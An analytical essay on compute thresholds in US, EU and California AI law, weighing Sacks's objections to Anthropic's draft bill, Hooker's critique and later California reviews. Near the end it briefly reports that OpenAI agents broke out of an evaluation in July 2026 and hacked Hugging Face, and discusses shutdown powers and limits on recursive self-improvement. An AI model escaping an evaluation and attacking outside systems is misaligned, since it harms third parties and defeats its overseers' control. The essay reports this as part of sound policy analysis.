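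The dispute intensified in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about 100 times below the leading models and that the cost would fall hardest on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

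Sacks is right about the compute threshold. A threshold 100 times below the frontier is looser than any relative threshold Kumar and Manning studied, and on its own it would cover a growing number of start-ups. But Anthropic's framework combines it with a revenue and spending test. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the test, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget is exempt however much compute it uses.

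The Chinese commentary *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) counts five companies that meet both of the framework's tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It gives no method, and five looks slightly low because Nvidia, for example, has a model at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch's list and almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But the number is clearly much closer to five than to "most of Silicon Valley".

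Sacks's claim is strongest as a prediction about what will "eventually" happen. Once a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $5 million, almost any AI company with $500 million in revenue could afford one, so the compute threshold would exclude almost none of them. The law would then cover large AI companies in general, including many far from the frontier. These wouldn't be small businesses, though, and the framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation, so rising prices alone wouldn't bring smaller ones in. Under the framework, a government agency would also review the criteria at least once a year.

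陈 makes a subtler version of Sacks's complaint, arguing that established labs can adapt to the rules most cheaply, while a company that wants to join them must first meet high compliance costs. This is probably true, but those costs are small compared with the cost of training. At the 2024 prices above, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $5 billion. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants and car makers. He accepts that large firms comply with regulation more easily, but doubts that regulation is the main reason an industry such as car-making is concentrated.

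Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. If Bullock is right, audits would cost developers little but give the government little useful information. Cimino has said that Anthropic will revise the draft, starting with the parts that would override state laws.

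### Revenue floors and rules for companies

A revenue floor keeps small companies exempt from the heavier duties as compute prices fall. Under all three state laws, a company with $20 million in revenue stays exempt however cheap 10^26 FLOP becomes. The floor also exempts well-funded labs with few customers, but Anthropic's spending test would cover them because they would soon spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

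Unlike the state laws, Anthropic's revenue floor counts only revenue from AI. If Aramco trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, its oil sales would make it a large developer under the state laws, but Anthropic's test would exempt it until its AI business or AI research budget was large. The right level for the floor is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, a fifth of the company's later figure.

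Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a more thorough remedy, which is to regulate companies instead of models. The rules would apply to a developer based on a characteristic such as its yearly spending on AI research, and they would cover how it runs its whole business. This deals with the growth in the number of models, because a lab that releases ten models above the threshold is still one company for the regulator to supervise and needs only one safety framework. Deciding when a modified model counts as a new one also becomes less important. But regulators would have to decide what counts as AI research spending, which is harder to define than a number of operations and easier for a large group to move between subsidiaries.

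The EU has adopted neither remedy. If training costs keep falling and the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, European rules will cover small developers well before American rules do.

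## Whether compute selects the right models

A high threshold spares small companies, but it is useful only if the dangerous models end up above it. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, claim only that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk." They reason that more compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk.

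### From compute to risk

Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, which for a language model means the next token. It falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and its simplest form is

loss ≈ k × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and k and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. OpenAI researchers put α at about 0.05 in an early scaling law from 2020. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%. But a scaling law holds only for one kind of model and one training method. Better data or a better algorithm gives a lower loss for the same compute.

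Loss predicts capability less reliably than compute predicts loss. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of these, even larger models did better again. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate for the whole attack rises from 11% to 60%. A scaling law for loss doesn't show how much compute that improvement takes.

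Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler concede that some risks may fall as models improve and make fewer mistakes. They think it is currently impossible to say which effect is larger.

Each imperfect correlation weakens the link between compute and risk. If all three were 0.8, to pick a number for illustration, and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3 ≈ 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Compute would then be a poor way to rank two frontier models, but it might still separate frontier models from the thousands of models trained with a millionth as much compute.

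### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab in 2024, thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base rules on. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that better data and training methods increasingly achieve gains that once required more compute, and that nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

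Her most striking evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, she finds a growing number of large models that score below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. (Cohere made Aya 23 and another of the small models she cites.)

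These comparisons count parameters, though, and the laws count operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The standard estimate then gives

Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters as the smaller model but only about five times as much training compute. Hooker's point holds because the model with less compute still scored higher, but the result is much less surprising when the models are compared by compute. Both models are also well below every threshold. The leaderboard mostly shows that a large model can be bad. The case for thresholds depends on the claim that the best models take a lot of compute, and comparing the best small models with mediocre large ones doesn't test that claim.

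Her argument about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers have a poor record of forecasting which abilities appear at which scale, so a regulator can't know whether a threshold is set correctly. If it is too low, it covers too many models, and if it is too high, it becomes "decorative". Heim and Koessler agree that nobody can predict what a model beyond the current frontier will do, but they conclude that regulators should look at those models first. That is a good reason to watch the largest runs, though it doesn't show that smaller ones are safe.

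Hooker also objects that existing models already do harm. Models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP produce toxic text and leak private data. The two sides disagree less than it seems on this point, because Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would address privacy and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models, and discrimination in hiring or education mainly through rules on those uses.

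Hooker recommends replacing the fixed threshold with one set each year at a percentile of the models released that year, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The percentile would keep the threshold up to date, but it would depend on how many small models developers released. If they released many more, the threshold would fall even if frontier models had not changed. Hooker also warns that the rules leave so much about counting FLOP unspecified that developers could exploit the gaps.

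### What later tests can correct

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges the threshold's purpose. If the threshold only selects models for closer examination, it can be crude, because later evaluations will identify which of the selected models are dangerous.

Testing the models above a compute threshold corrects only one kind of error. If one of these models turns out to be harmless, its developer has paid for some unnecessary tests and can then drop the precautions, if the law allows it. But nobody has to test a dangerous model below the threshold, so making the tests more accurate doesn't help. The threshold therefore has to catch nearly every dangerous model, which makes its description as a "very crude" filter worrying.

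The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The criteria include the model's size, its training data and how many people use it, but the Commission would still have to notice the model first. California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent provision, so a general-purpose model below 10^26 FLOP stays outside their rules however capable it is.

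A dangerous biological model might fall far below a general compute threshold. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general one. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on data quality. A threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers, including academic ones, which is what compute thresholds are supposed to avoid. The order's biological threshold ended when Trump revoked the order, and the state laws have no equivalent.

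### Which way the threshold should move

Better algorithms turn this weakness into a dilemma. Each year, a given capability takes less compute, and compute gets cheaper. If the compute needed falls threefold a year (an assumption) and price-performance keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP and $520 million in 2024 would get cheaper as follows:

| Year | Compute for the same capability | Cost |
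|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | $520 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million |

If models became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP in 2024, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 10^24 FLOP by 2028 to keep covering the same capability. A training run of that size would cost $1.7 million, which small start-ups and some university labs could afford, so the law would no longer burden only a few rich companies.

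Raising the threshold has the opposite drawback. If it rose fourfold a year, in step with the largest training runs, it would reach 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. Because algorithms would also have improved for two years, a model trained with just under that amount would be about as capable as one that would have taken 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2024. The law would still cover only a few developers, but it would exempt models far more capable than those that worried lawmakers when they wrote it.

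Heim and Koessler say it "is not obvious" whether to raise or lower the threshold. More efficient algorithms and a growing number of attackers are reasons to lower it. Reasons to raise it are evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless, a growing burden on smaller developers, and improvements in society's ability to withstand attacks. In 2024 they thought it most important to cover models beyond what was then the frontier. A threshold below the frontier would give a margin of safety but would be the most likely to burden companies whose models proved harmless.

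The main reassurance is that the most capable models still come from the largest training runs. Better algorithms help rich developers too, so a small company that catches up with last year's frontier is usually still behind this year's. By then regulators have had a chance to examine the dangerous abilities in the larger models where they first appeared. That warning is useful, but it doesn't make later, smaller models with the same abilities safe unless society has used the delay to protect itself. The delay may also be short, since under the table's assumptions the price of a capability falls about seventeenfold in two years.

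### Compute spent after pre-training

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute has held up less well than the rest of their paper. They argued that fine-tuning runs were small, that remeasuring compute would be difficult, and that scaling laws described only the effect of pre-training compute, which left no empirical basis for adding fine-tuning compute to the total.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score for each attempt, has since made post-training runs much larger. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for each stage, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. That model would be above the threshold under the state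 laws, which count both stages, but below it under Heim and Koessler's advice.

Remeasuring compute is still impractical for a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model. It is much easier for a lab that does its own reinforcement learning, because the lab plans the run in advance and knows how many chips it is using. A rule that counted the original developer's large post-training runs and ignored small changes by others would remove most of the practical difficulty.

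Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They therefore advise regulators to base the threshold on finished products such as ChatGPT, and perhaps to set it about a factor of ten lower to allow for future improvements. That margin would not cover the top of the estimated range. They also expect the gains to be limited, so that a heavily refined small model would not "leapfrog" one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. But they acknowledge that pre-training might come to matter less, which would make compute a worse proxy.

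Any count of training operations leaves out the compute that a model uses when it runs, an objection Hooker raised in 2024. A model can work on a hard problem for longer, or try it many times and keep the best answer, and OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more thinking time. Customers often decide how much of this compute to buy after the model's release, so the developer can't include it in the total before training. Evaluations can account for it only if testers give the model as much time and money as a determined attacker would, and a model below the threshold need not be evaluated.

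### Frontier models below 10^26

The American threshold already appears to exclude some frontier models. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Outside figures are much higher. David Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it called that figure speculative. McCandlish said "most", not "all", so these figures don't strictly contradict him. Sacks may have been thinking of the very largest runs, and the two men may have counted different stages of training.

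McCandlish's account of Anthropic's own models should count for more than outside estimates, since the company knows how much compute it used. Epoch inferred the compute of many models from their benchmark scores, which overstates the compute of efficient models. Such estimates also can't show that capability tracks compute, because they assume it does. But Anthropic has an interest in the question, since it wants a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the best argument for one is that some frontier models fall below 10^26.

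If McCandlish is right, the claim that the most capable models come from the largest runs needs qualifying. It may still hold roughly, since a run just under 10^26 FLOP is enormous and almost certainly above the European threshold, but it no longer supports using 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models. On Sacks's figure, lawmakers could raise the state threshold because the frontier is ten times higher, whereas McCandlish's figure implies that the threshold is already too high.

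The state laws would still cover Anthropic if it had trained at least one model above the compute threshold. But developers must produce transparency reports only for models above the threshold, so most of that year's Claude models would not need one.

### California's reviews

Before California passed SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against relying on compute alone for most purposes. The report, by an expert group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It recommends that lawmakers combine compute with other measures and be ready to replace the metric itself, not just the threshold number.

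The defenders partly agree with this. Heim and Koessler also oppose using compute alone, but they would add the other measures mostly at the next stage, after compute has selected the models. The California report is more willing to use them in deciding whom a policy covers, which could catch a widely used or unusually capable model trained with modest compute. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cites the report in its findings, but compute remained the law's only test of a general-purpose model. The law's revenue floor applies to the company and doesn't measure how dangerous its model is.

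SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to a California review that McCandlish cites, the 10^26 compute threshold left incidents like this one out of scope.

Compute may not be the whole explanation. SB 53 also limits which events developers must report, and a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Lowering the compute threshold would not require developers to report a break-in that hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier SB 1047. But that bill had the same 10^26 threshold and added a cost condition, so it would not have closed a gap left by the compute threshold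 either.

The review McCandlish had in mind is probably the state report that Newsom released on November 18, 2026. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that California

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment,
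- expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency,
- gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, explains that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. None of these recommendations is a new compute threshold. The first departs most from the defenders' argument, because standards for "all AI companies", taken literally, would reach firms that have never trained a large model. The size of that burden would depend on standards the state hasn't written.

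Another report from the same month, *Trust but Verify* (2026), lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's policy for years. The Carnegie Endowment published it, and two of its thirteen authors work at GovAI. The report supports SB 53 as a first step but says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the state report's recommendations starting in January, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. The state report is separate from the California Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.
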